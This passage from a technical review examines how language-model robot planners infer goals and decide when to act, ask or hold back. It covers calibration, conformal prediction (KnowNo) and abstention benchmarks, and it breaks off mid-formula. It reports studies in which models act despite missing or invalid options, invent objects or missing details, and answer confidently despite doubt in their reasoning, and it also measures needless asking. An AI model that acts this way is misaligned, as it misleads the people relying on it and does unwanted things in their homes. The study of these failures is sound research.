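*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asks a model the same question repeatedly, takes the most common answer, and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. A training method called CalibSFT cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Household requests vary enough that many will be unfamiliar, and an 18-point gap could mean that a reported 90% is really 72%, which is too low for slicing the loaf.

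The 2026 version of GOOD compares goals in pairs, so the model only has to choose one goal from each pair. However, a goal's win rate in these comparisons isn't the probability that the person wants it.

### GOOD's multiple-choice tests

Ma and colleagues tested the first version's role-play scoring separately from the rest of the planner. They used multiple-choice questions with five answers each and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every answer in four ways, which gave 20 candidate goals per question. The software then scored the original wording of the correct answer under each goal. They counted the result as correct if any of the four rephrasings of the correct answer ranked first.

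Llama 3 8B answered 94.4% of questions correctly without the unspecified goal on the list and 93.2% with it. The larger Llama 3 70B scored 88.3% and 86.4%. Both models did far better than random guessing, which would score about 20%, but the task was mostly to recognise a paraphrase, much like matching "I'd like a glass of lemonade" to "the person wants lemonade to drink". A person who asks for "something refreshing" gives the robot much less information about what they want.

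Adding the unspecified goal can't change the order of the other 20. The smaller model's drop of 1.2 percentage points is therefore the share of questions on which the unspecified goal displaced a correct answer from first place. In a home, these would be false alarms. The robot would look for new goals or hold back even though it already had the right one. The test included no question for which "none of these" was the right answer, so it doesn't show how often the scoring would detect a missing goal.

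For the 2026 version, Ma and colleagues used 30 questions and ran each test three times. One test again used 20 rephrased answers, so the list always included the correct goal. In the other, a language model generated ten goals from the question, which might not include the correct one.

| Method | Correct goal certain to be listed | Goals generated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33.3% |
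| Choosing the most likely goal (two models) | 58.9% and 63.3% | 32.2% and 34.4% |
| Stating a probability for every goal (two models) | 61.1% and 55.6% | 26.7% and 33.3% |
| Answering the question without a goal list | Not tested | 36.7% |
| Answering from a summary of the question | Not tested | 33.3% |

Pairwise comparison was far better at finding the right goal on a complete list, but it lost that advantage when a model had to write the list. Ranking only reorders the goals it receives, so

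accuracy = share of lists containing the true goal × share of those lists on which it ranks first

If one list in three contains the true goal, even perfect ranking is correct only 33% of the time. Ranking that is right for 60% of the lists containing the true goal would score 20% overall. The simpler prompts scored well above 20%, so the generated lists were probably easier to rank than the rephrased answers, or contained the true goal more than a third of the time. Either way, the robot would usually have ended up with the wrong goal.

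These results may understate how well GOOD would do in a real conversation, where it can add goals after every answer. Some multiple-choice questions also make little sense without their choices. In Ghose and colleagues' cooking simulation, where a language model also had to come up with the goals, the true dish was among BALI's top three 98% of the time. Generating a good list of goals may be much easier when the robot knows that the person is cooking.

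The test also has only 30 questions. The difference between 26.7% and 36.7% is three questions, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

Neither test measures calibration, because both count only whether the right goal ranks first. A correct goal ranked first with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. To measure calibration, Ma and colleagues would have to group the goals by the probability GOOD assigned and count how many in each group were correct. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 85% of the goals assigned between 80% and 90%, for example, should be correct.

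### Guessing a goal from a few actions

In GOOD's tests, the evidence is a written question or answer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a goal from actions instead. It uses problems from four standard puzzles for planning programs, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. The model receives the rules, the starting position, an average of about 14 candidate goals, and between 10% and 100% of the actions someone took towards one of those goals. The model gives the goals scores that add up to one, then lists those tied for first place.

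For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program based on "landmarks", actions that every plan for a goal must include. Opening the closed fridge, for example, is a landmark for fetching the water inside it. The program ranks goals by the share of their landmarks observed so far.

The table gives averages over all four puzzles. An answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among those tied for first.

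| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | With 30% | With 100% | Goals named with 10% of actions | With 30% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

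The better models listed four or five goals when given 10% of the actions, which is sensible with such weak evidence. But GPT-5.4 narrowed its answer too quickly. When given 30% of the actions instead of 10%, it listed two goals instead of 4.6, and its accuracy fell by ten percentage points. In the hardest puzzle, in which robots move containers around a dock, it was given half the actions and listed an average of 1.1 goals out of about seven, and it was right 26% of the time. A household robot that behaved this way would form a guess and stop asking questions before it had enough evidence to test it.

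GPT-4o was no more accurate when it saw every action than when it saw 10% of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to combine the new evidence. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing, so a planner needs a default for empty replies.

The models' explanations often contradicted their scores. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a particular block, although several did. In another, it identified facts that separated the goals and then gave every goal the same score. The prompt was written so that the scores came before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have guided the scores. Gusmão and colleagues suggest reversing the order. Until someone shows that this works, a robot's reasonable explanation is poor evidence that its probabilities are sound.

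The order of the candidate goals also affected their scores. All the models tended to overlook goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the one at the top. A planner could reduce this bias by shuffling the list several times and averaging the scores, but this would require more calls to the model.

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time of the study, and its successors may integrate evidence better. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-20B, has openly available weights, but it took around two minutes per problem on the researchers' computer. Inferring goals is easier in these puzzles than in a home in one respect, because the true goal is always on the list. This study doesn't measure calibration either, because the researchers recorded which goals came first but not whether the scores matched how often those goals were correct.

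### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

With conformal prediction, a planner can use badly calibrated scores without correcting them. This statistical method uses examples with known answers to find how low the score of a right answer tends to go, then keeps every option that scores at least that high. Wang and colleagues' planner, the one with a "Remain idle" option, sets its threshold this way.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language-model planning with KnowNo, which they describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*. KnowNo works as follows:

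1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers the multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability of each letter. Every answer is one letter long, so length can't distort the scores.
3. The software keeps the options that score above a threshold. These form the prediction set.
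4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. If the right answer is E, the person supplies the missing action, and if the right answer isn't in the set, they halt the robot.

Option E resembles GOOD's unspecified goal, but it stands for a missing action, not a missing goal.

To set the threshold, the designers collect a calibration set of N scenarios and mark the right letter in each. A scenario's nonconformity score is

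κ = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right letter

A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. If the user accepts a failure rate of ε, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the score q̂ in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. The prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios, and the model gave the correct letters probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. If the user accepts failure 20% of the time, the cutoff is the nonconformity score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, counting from the lowest. That score is 0.70 (1 − 0.30), so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. The table shows what it would do in four invented kitchen cases.

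| Bring water | Bring orange | Open window | Turn on fan | Not listed | Options kept | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Water | Brings water |
| 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Water, orange | Asks |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Water | Brings water |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | None | Asks |

Whether the robot asks or acts depends on whether a rival goal also passes the threshold, so it asks in a case where water scores 0.48 but acts in one where water scores 0.45. The method doesn't assume that the scores are probabilities of being right, which would make this behavior look odd.

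If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among them. In eight of those positions it is no higher than q̂, so the prediction set has an 80% chance of including the right option, however poor the model's scores are. Poor scores make the sets larger and lead to more questions, but they don't increase the failure rate.

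### What the guarantee covers

In symbols, if y is the right option and C is the prediction set, conformal prediction guarantees that

P(y is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios, and a particular set may happen to be too easy. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which makes them 99% sure that their set is good enough. To guarantee 85% success with that confidence, they have to calibrate for about 89%.

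If each of ten independent steps in a task had an 85% chance of success, the whole task would succeed only about 20% of the time. To make the guarantee cover the whole task, KnowNo scores each example task by the lowest probability that the model assigned to a right answer at any step, and sets the threshold from those scores.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, that the text describes the scene correctly, that the person answers accurately, and that the robot can carry out what it chooses. New scenarios may not resemble the old ones after people move house, have children or buy a new stove. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that this statistical assumption is less plausible when an agent takes a series of actions. Calibration also takes human effort. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and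 a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

Even when every assumption holds, the guaranteed success rate is an average over all requests. A robot with 85% success could get most requests involving the stove wrong while getting every drink request right. The method also counts all failures equally, so the user can't accept more risk with a glass than with a pan of hot oil unless the designers calibrate those actions separately.

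Designers could apply the same method to GOOD's candidate goals, counting the unspecified goal as the right answer whenever the true goal is missing. But if the true goal were missing two times in three, as it may have been in the 30-question test, an 85% guarantee would require the prediction set to include the unspecified goal on more than half of all turns. The robot would avoid many wrong guesses mainly by continuing to ask questions. Better lists of goals would reduce the number of questions by including the true goal more often, which a better threshold can't do.

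### KnowNo's robot trials

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food for a simulated person who preferred eggs and fruit to doughnuts and sweets. The other worked in an office kitchen, where one request was "place the bowl in the microwave" when both a plastic and a metal bowl were on the counter.

The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with "Simple Set", which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a target, as if the model's scores were accurate. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

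| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan in both experiments and asked for help less often than Simple Set. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It also needed a lot of help when sorting food, asking at least one question in 92% of trials.

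These trials used PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. When the researchers ran the kitchen planner with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B. It still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help with 86% of tasks. Its bad scores caused the extra questions, as the theory predicts.

### Fewer and better questions

A robot can have a high success rate and still ask needless questions or act carelessly. KnowNo counts a prediction set as successful if it contains what the person wants, so a robot that always offers all its options would have a perfect success rate. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) added the over-ask rate, which is how often the robot asks when the request is clear, and the overstep rate, which is how often it is wrong when it acts without asking.

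Their planner uses a store of 400 worked examples. For each example, a language model is given a request and the right options, and it explains why they are right. When a new request arrives, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model reasons about the request before choosing. It can then name the suitable options directly or use conformal prediction to select them. The table shows the results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, with a target of 85% for the conformal methods.

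| Planner | Success | Asked for help | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate | Exactly the right options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

KnowNo came close to its 85% target, but it was wrong more than a third of the times it acted without asking. This error rate matters more to a person at home than overall success, because nobody has checked those actions beforehand. Worked examples lowered the rate to 22% with conformal prediction and to 4% with the direct method, which doesn't use it. The direct method did better on every measure of error, but it has no guarantee of success. Liang and colleagues also warn that their planner can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, such as a vague request and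 a gap in the model's own knowledge.

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, try to improve the scores themselves. They renamed the method LBAP in a later version, *LBAP*, last revised in 2025. Like SayCan, LAP multiplies the language model's probability for each action by an estimate of whether the action is feasible:

new score = letter probability × feasibility

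One estimate of feasibility is 1 if every object in the action is present and 0 if any is missing, which rules out actions involving imaginary objects. Another is the probability that a language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe". Suppose putting the metal bowl in the microwave scores 0.45 and using the plastic bowl scores 0.40. Multiplying these scores by feasibility estimates of 0.02 and 0.95 gives 0.009 and 0.38. Both original scores were above a threshold of 0.30, but now only the plastic bowl's is, so the robot no longer has to ask which bowl to use.

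In a kitchen test with a wheeled robot, LAP asked for help on 42% of tasks and KnowNo on 63% when both succeeded 70% of the time. In a simulation with blocks and bowls, LAP asked on 8.9% of tasks and KnowNo on 30.1% when both succeeded 60% of the time. Both success rates are low for a household robot. In the microwave example, if the person had meant the metal bowl, the robot would use the plastic one without explaining the danger of microwaving metal.

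Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, separate the reasons for uncertainty. Their method, CURE, estimates whether the request is ambiguous (A), how unfamiliar the task is (F), and how likely the plan is to succeed (p). With the weights they chose, the total is

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × A) × p + 30 × F

U is 0.26 for a clear request with A = 0, p = 0.8 and F = 0.002, and rises to 0.74 if the request is ambiguous, with A = 1. CURE measures unfamiliarity by training a small neural network to copy the outputs of a random one on known tasks. Large copying errors suggest that a task is new.

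CURE needs a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. But these can come from a separate open model that reads the request and the finished plan, so the planner can be a closed commercial model.

Yin and colleagues used a rank correlation to test how well each method's confidence tracked success. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

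| Method | Kitchen tasks | Blocks and bowls |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.328 |
| KnowNo's highest option probability | 0.336 | 0.302 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.635 |

Much of the benefit in the kitchen tasks came from asking a language model whether the request was ambiguous. That step alone gave a correlation of 0.433, nearly as high as CURE's. Introspective planning's correlation was only 0.030, possibly because it succeeded so often that there were few failures to predict.

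A good correlation doesn't show that U is calibrated. U can exceed 1 when a task is very unfamiliar, so it can't be a probability. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE needs a further calibration step, and new training data for new kinds of task. Until CURE is calibrated, a designer can use it to decide which plans to check first, but not to apply a 90% threshold in the loaf example.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so that a robot using conformal prediction asks for help less often. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) replaces the single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and conflict, and the robot then executes the request, asks for clarification or rejects it. Separate signals help because a planner can be equally unsure when two cups match a request and when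 none does, but asking which cup the person meant helps only in the first case. The three responses don't include waiting to see which cup the person reaches for.

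## Tests of whether models decline to act when they should

A wait option protects a person only if the system selects it at the right moment. The first version of GOOD uses a software rule that can keep the robot still whatever the planner would choose. In the 2026 version, Ma and colleagues list "no action" among the language model's options, but the model doesn't have to choose it.

A planner can act when it shouldn't because the score used to decide whether to act is wrong, or because the model picks another option when it should pick "do nothing". Nobody has reported how often either failure happens in GOOD, but researchers have tested whether models choose an option to decline when given exam questions, software tools and pictures of robot workspaces.

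### Two error rates

A planner can act when it should hold back, or hold back when it should act. The two error rates are

false-action rate = cases where it wrongly acted / cases where it should have held back

missed-action rate = cases where it wrongly held back / cases where it should have acted

The table compares three invented planners on 100 requests to a robot. The robot's list of actions includes a right one for 80 of the requests and none for the other 20. In this example, a planner that acts on one of the 80 always picks the right action. As in the earlier loaf example, a wanted action gains 1 point and an unwanted one loses 9.

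| Planner | Right actions | Wrong actions | Accuracy | False-action rate | Missed-action rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% | −100 |
| Always waits | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Selective | 60 | 2 | 78% | 10% | 25% | +42 |

The planner that always acts has the highest accuracy but also does the most damage. Always waiting avoids wrong moves but gives no help, yet it would score 100% on a test that contained only the 20 requests that no option fits. Several of the tests below contain only requests of this kind.

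### When none of the answers is right

The simplest test of a "do nothing" option listed among the choices is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is "none of the above". Earlier models did badly on these questions. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), average accuracy fell from about 63% to 28.5% when that phrase replaced the correct answer. *None of the Others* (2025) found drops of 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers one explanation, which is that models look for the best available option without checking whether it is good enough.

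A model may also pick a wrong answer because it never knew the right one. To distinguish this from a failure to abstain, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, deleted the correct option, and let the model choose one of the other nine or answer "ABSTAIN". They then looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

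| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Wrong picks after deletion | Wrong picks on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The wrong picks are false actions, and few of them happened because the model didn't know the right answer. GPT-5 picked a wrong answer to one in ten questions that it could reliably solve. The missed-action rate is unknown because the models had the option to abstain only when the right answer was missing.

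The wording of the abstention instruction made a large difference. The results above come from a prompt that said, "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." When the prompt instead said to abstain if unsure, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of wrong picks on questions it had always solved rose from 9.1% to 32.5%. A robot's prompt should therefore state that the list may contain nothing suitable. GOOD's 2026 prompt includes such a statement for "no action".

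Changing the penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect. A correct answer earned b = 4 points and a wrong one lost c = 0.5, 1 or 2. A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 11%, 20% or 33% sure, respectively, according to the break-even formula c / (b + c). GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong picks on solved questions stayed at about 13% at all three penalties. The model may have ignored the penalty, or been so confident in its wrong picks that no penalty in this range mattered. Either way, a designer can't assume that a planner will be more careful if the prompt states a larger penalty for mistakes.

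Mathematics may also be an easy case, since a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. On 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong answer 46.5% of the time. Kim and Jung caution that the two question sets differ in other ways, including the number of options.

Even in mathematics, it can be hard to establish that every answer on a list is wrong. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. After the answer "1:04" was deleted, the list still contained "15:60", which is also correct. Removing 119 questions with such flaws lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong picks from 17.5% to 11.6%. Household requests are less exact, so a test of robots would need people to agree on which requests have no suitable action.

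### Near misses and wording

Models reject a list of options more often when the options are obviously wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models on lists in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models selected it 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices were random, and 79% to 88% of the time when the others were plausible wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. On lists drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases, they selected it 7% to 37% of the time.

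A list of household actions contains many that nearly match a request but don't fulfil it. If a person asks the robot to turn down the heat under a pan and the list has only Toggle On/Off, switching the ring off may ruin the meal. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of error in problems about dividing goods fairly. When no listed solution met a strict condition, models tended to choose one that met a weaker version of it.

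A confidence gate can also fail when the wrong options are nearly right. In another test, *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* removed the "none of the above" option and recorded the models' confidence in whatever they chose. Their average confidence was between 0.74 and 0.87 on the court cases and on a set of questions about choosing software tools, although every option was wrong. A gate that let the robot act above 0.7 would often have let it act on a wrong choice.

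Models seem to underrate "none of the above" even when they have visual input. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, and most gave that option a probability near zero even when it was correct. KnowNo relies on the same kind of probability for its "not listed" option, though its calibration can compensate for a consistent bias.

Small models may also favour familiar options. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), when "none of the above" was correct, Qwen2.5-7B chose it only 3.2% of the time and usually picked a well-known name instead. The opt-out's label can also affect the result. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 chose the correct opt-out from five options 17% of the time when it was labelled "Something else" and 32% when it was labelled "None of the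 above". With 11 options, the rate was only 11% to 12% under either label. GPT-3.5 is outdated, but the result is a reason to test "no action", "wait" and "remain idle" separately before choosing a label for a robot.

### Unanswerable questions and longer reasoning

Many requests fail because information is missing. For example, you can't calculate a dog's dose of a medicine at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

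Results ranged from almost perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Surprisingly, two reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

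Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning models abstain less because their training rewards correct final answers, which teaches them to give one. Among models saved at successive stages of training, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of thought made it more accurate, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The results for o1 were mixed, so the effect may not hold for every reasoning model.

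This benchmark also measures needless abstention through precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. In a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, a model that abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones with 90% precision also abstains on about seven that it should have answered, so its missed-action rate is about 7%. Precision was generally high, and a prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without lowering precision much.

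Since the doubt often appears in the reasoning, software could in principle detect it there and stop the robot. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers don't reflect this. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, precision fell, which suggests that a robot that stopped at every written doubt would miss many chances to help.

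The benchmark also counts an answer with caveats, or an answer to only part of the question, as abstention. That is too lenient for a robot, because one that expresses reservations about slicing a loaf and then slices it has not abstained.

### When not to call a tool

Choosing a software tool is the text task most like choosing from a robot's action list. The model receives a list of tools and decides whether to call one. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) has 3,652 test questions. The right response was a tool call for about a third, a follow-up question for slightly fewer, and "unable to answer" for the rest. Many of the unsuitable tools were closely related to the question, such as a tool that looks up student records for a question about grades.

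In the 258 cases where the list of tools was empty, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred to call a tool 67% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 models did so 21% to 23% of the time.

Ross and colleagues then trained their own models to hold back. One method showed the model examples of correct responses, and the other, preference training, showed it a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. They also tested the trained models on an established tool-calling benchmark, which gives figures for both kinds of case. The table shows results for the model with 8 billion parameters.

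| Training | Correct call when a tool fits | Calls a tool when none fits | Calls a tool when none is provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 62.2% | 63.7% | 19% |
| Adding examples of holding back | 57.5% | 39.0% | 7.0% |
| Preference training | 62.5% | 21.9% | 1.2% |

Examples alone made the model more cautious but also worse at calling tools when it should. Preference training cut false actions by about two-thirds with no loss of correct calls, which shows that more restraint doesn't always make a model less helpful. In the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, however, correct calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. The first column doesn't give the missed-action rate directly, because it also counts a call with a wrong detail as incorrect.

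### Robot instructions that nobody could carry out as given

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues' *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about robots. They used 1,250 photographs from robot datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Each model received a photograph and an instruction, then described what it would do as the robot. Another model classified each reply as acting or abstaining, which included asking for clarification. Its classifications matched human labels 97.5% of the time.

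The table shows how often three models declined to act on six of the eight kinds of instruction, and overall. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is a Google model built for planning robot tasks.

| Problem with the instruction | GPT-5.4 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | 10.4% | 31.7% | 75.2% |
| Several objects match | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| It depends on the person's taste | 16.9% | 60.3% | 31.8% |
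| "That" or "there" could mean anything | 19.3% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| It contradicts itself | 29.0% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| It assumes something false about the scene | 3.6% | 7.0% | 28.5% |
| All eight kinds | 12.9% | 16.5% | 39.0% |

The overall false-action rates are therefore 87%, 84% and 61%. The other models tested include Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 74%, and Qwen 3.5 27B, at 91%. GPT-5.4 never held back when several objects matched the description. Its most common error, in 964 cases, was to choose one possible target and proceed as if the person had named it. In another 430 cases it invented an object. More reasoning again made results worse, with GPT-5.4 Mini holding back 14.2% of the time with no extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting.

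Some of these errors would do little harm. If a person asks for a wooden block and several are on the table, any of them may be acceptable, and trying to turn off a monitor that is already off changes nothing. By the break-even rule, guessing can be better than asking when a wrong guess would do little harm. The test gives such guesses the same weight as putting the wrong object in the oven, so its rates measure a tendency to act rather than the damage a robot would cause.

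The standard prompt also didn't present abstaining as an acceptable response. When Yeke and colleagues added a paragraph that did so and listed the situations that call for it, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 abstained on 90.8% of a 1,000-instruction subset, up from 18.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 88.3%, up from 15.4%. Adding worked examples raised the rates slightly, to 93.6% and 88.6%.

This is the best evidence that an explicit option to hold back can work for robots, but it is incomplete. The new paragraph named almost exactly the kinds of problem in the test, and a real home will produce others. More seriously, every instruction called for abstention, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The improvement might therefore have come with a high missed-action rate. Running the same prompts on ordinary instructions, such as picking up the only cup on the table, would show whether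 it did.

### Assistants that help without being asked

A robot that offers help on its own initiative has to judge whether the person needs any. *To Help or Not to Help* (Tanneberg, Ocker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example called Attentive Support. The robot sat at a table with two people, followed their conversation and the objects in front of them, and used a language model to decide when and how to help and when to stay silent. If one person asks the other for a bottle, such a robot should normally do nothing, but it might help if the other person can't reach the bottle.

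Tanneberg and colleagues report that, across a varied set of scenarios, the robot helped when required and otherwise didn't disturb the group. The language model decided when to stay silent, as it does when doing nothing is an option on a menu. Prepared scenarios can show that a model is able to make that choice, but not how often it would interrupt an ordinary dinner, where most remarks need no response from a robot.

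*Proactive Agent* (2024) tested software assistants that suggest tasks after watching what a person does on a computer. It counted a false alarm when the assistant proposed a task the person didn't need. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually offered help when people needed it but often also offered it when they didn't, even when instructed to offer only essential help. Further training on examples of people accepting and rejecting suggestions reduced false alarms in smaller models.

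The best-known result from that work is an F1 score of 66.47%, which *HALO* (2026), a newer benchmark for such assistants, cites. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of needed help that the assistant offered:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score doesn't count the times an assistant correctly stays silent. If people needed help at half of all moments, an assistant that offered it at every moment would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 67%. A score near that level is therefore not very informative without the false-alarm rate. Comparing scores between studies doesn't help much either, because each study uses its own dataset, as the survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) points out.

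*PRISM* (2026) goes back to using a gate. It estimates the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept it, and the assistant speaks only if the probability of acceptance passes a threshold. That threshold depends on how likely the person is to need help and how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. This resembles the earlier rule in which the robot needs less confidence as the harm from waiting grows. Patel and Chernova's GAP also uses a gate, and its robot does nothing when no proposed move passes its checks.

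In *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), a model acting as a shop assistant forecasts what would follow from each of five responses, including waiting ("Hold"), before choosing one. The researchers remove only the forecast for "Hold" to measure its value. A household planner could also forecast the result of waiting. If it predicts that the person is about to open the window, it can choose to wait because it expects a good result, rather than because it found nothing to do.

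### From text tasks to action lists

Models hold back much more often when the prompt says plainly that they may and describes when they should. Kim and Jung found this with mathematics, Kirichenko and colleagues with general questions, and Yeke and colleagues with robot scenes. Extra reasoning has been a poor substitute for that instruction in the models tested so far. Both results probably apply to robot action lists. The difficulty of near misses probably does too, because people want many things that a short action list doesn't cover, but the size of the effect in a kitchen is unknown.

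The exact setup in GOOD's 2026 version has not been tested. Yeke and colleagues' models wrote free-form plans, whereas GOOD's planner picks from named actions, including "no action" and "have dialogue". A model might rarely choose "no action" because it asks a question instead, which would often be an improvement. The tests described here also score one decision at a time, but a planner in a home would face the choice every turn. If its errors were independent, a false-action rate of 10% would give it a 65% chance of acting wrongly at least once in ten turns that called for waiting.

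A direct test would show the model each kitchen scene twice, once with a suitable action on the list and once with that action removed. Researchers could then report how often the robot acts when it should do nothing and how often it does nothing when it should act, with the "do nothing" option alone, the score gate alone, and both together. Using both should reduce false actions, but by less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, because an unsuitable action that seems almost right can both be chosen by the model and score high enough to pass the gate. The robot would also miss more chances to help. If the model and the gate each independently rejected 10% of suitable actions, the robot would miss 19% of them.

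## Studies with people on unwanted and missing help

Abstention tests count a wrong action and a missed chance to help as one error each, but a person living with the robot may mind one much more than the other. The most detailed experiments on this involve shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software adds movements. The software must infer which object the person is steering towards, so it has to either wait until the goal is clear or help before then. These experiments predate language-model planners, but GOOD's planner faces the same choice.

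### Waiting until the goal is clear

Predict-then-blend, a method that Dragan and Srinivasa described in 2013, mostly waits. The software predicts the single most likely goal, works out how it would move the arm towards that goal, and mixes this movement with the person's command. In a simple version,

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × software's command

The software's share, α, rises with its confidence. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, tested a version that measures confidence by distance:

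confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

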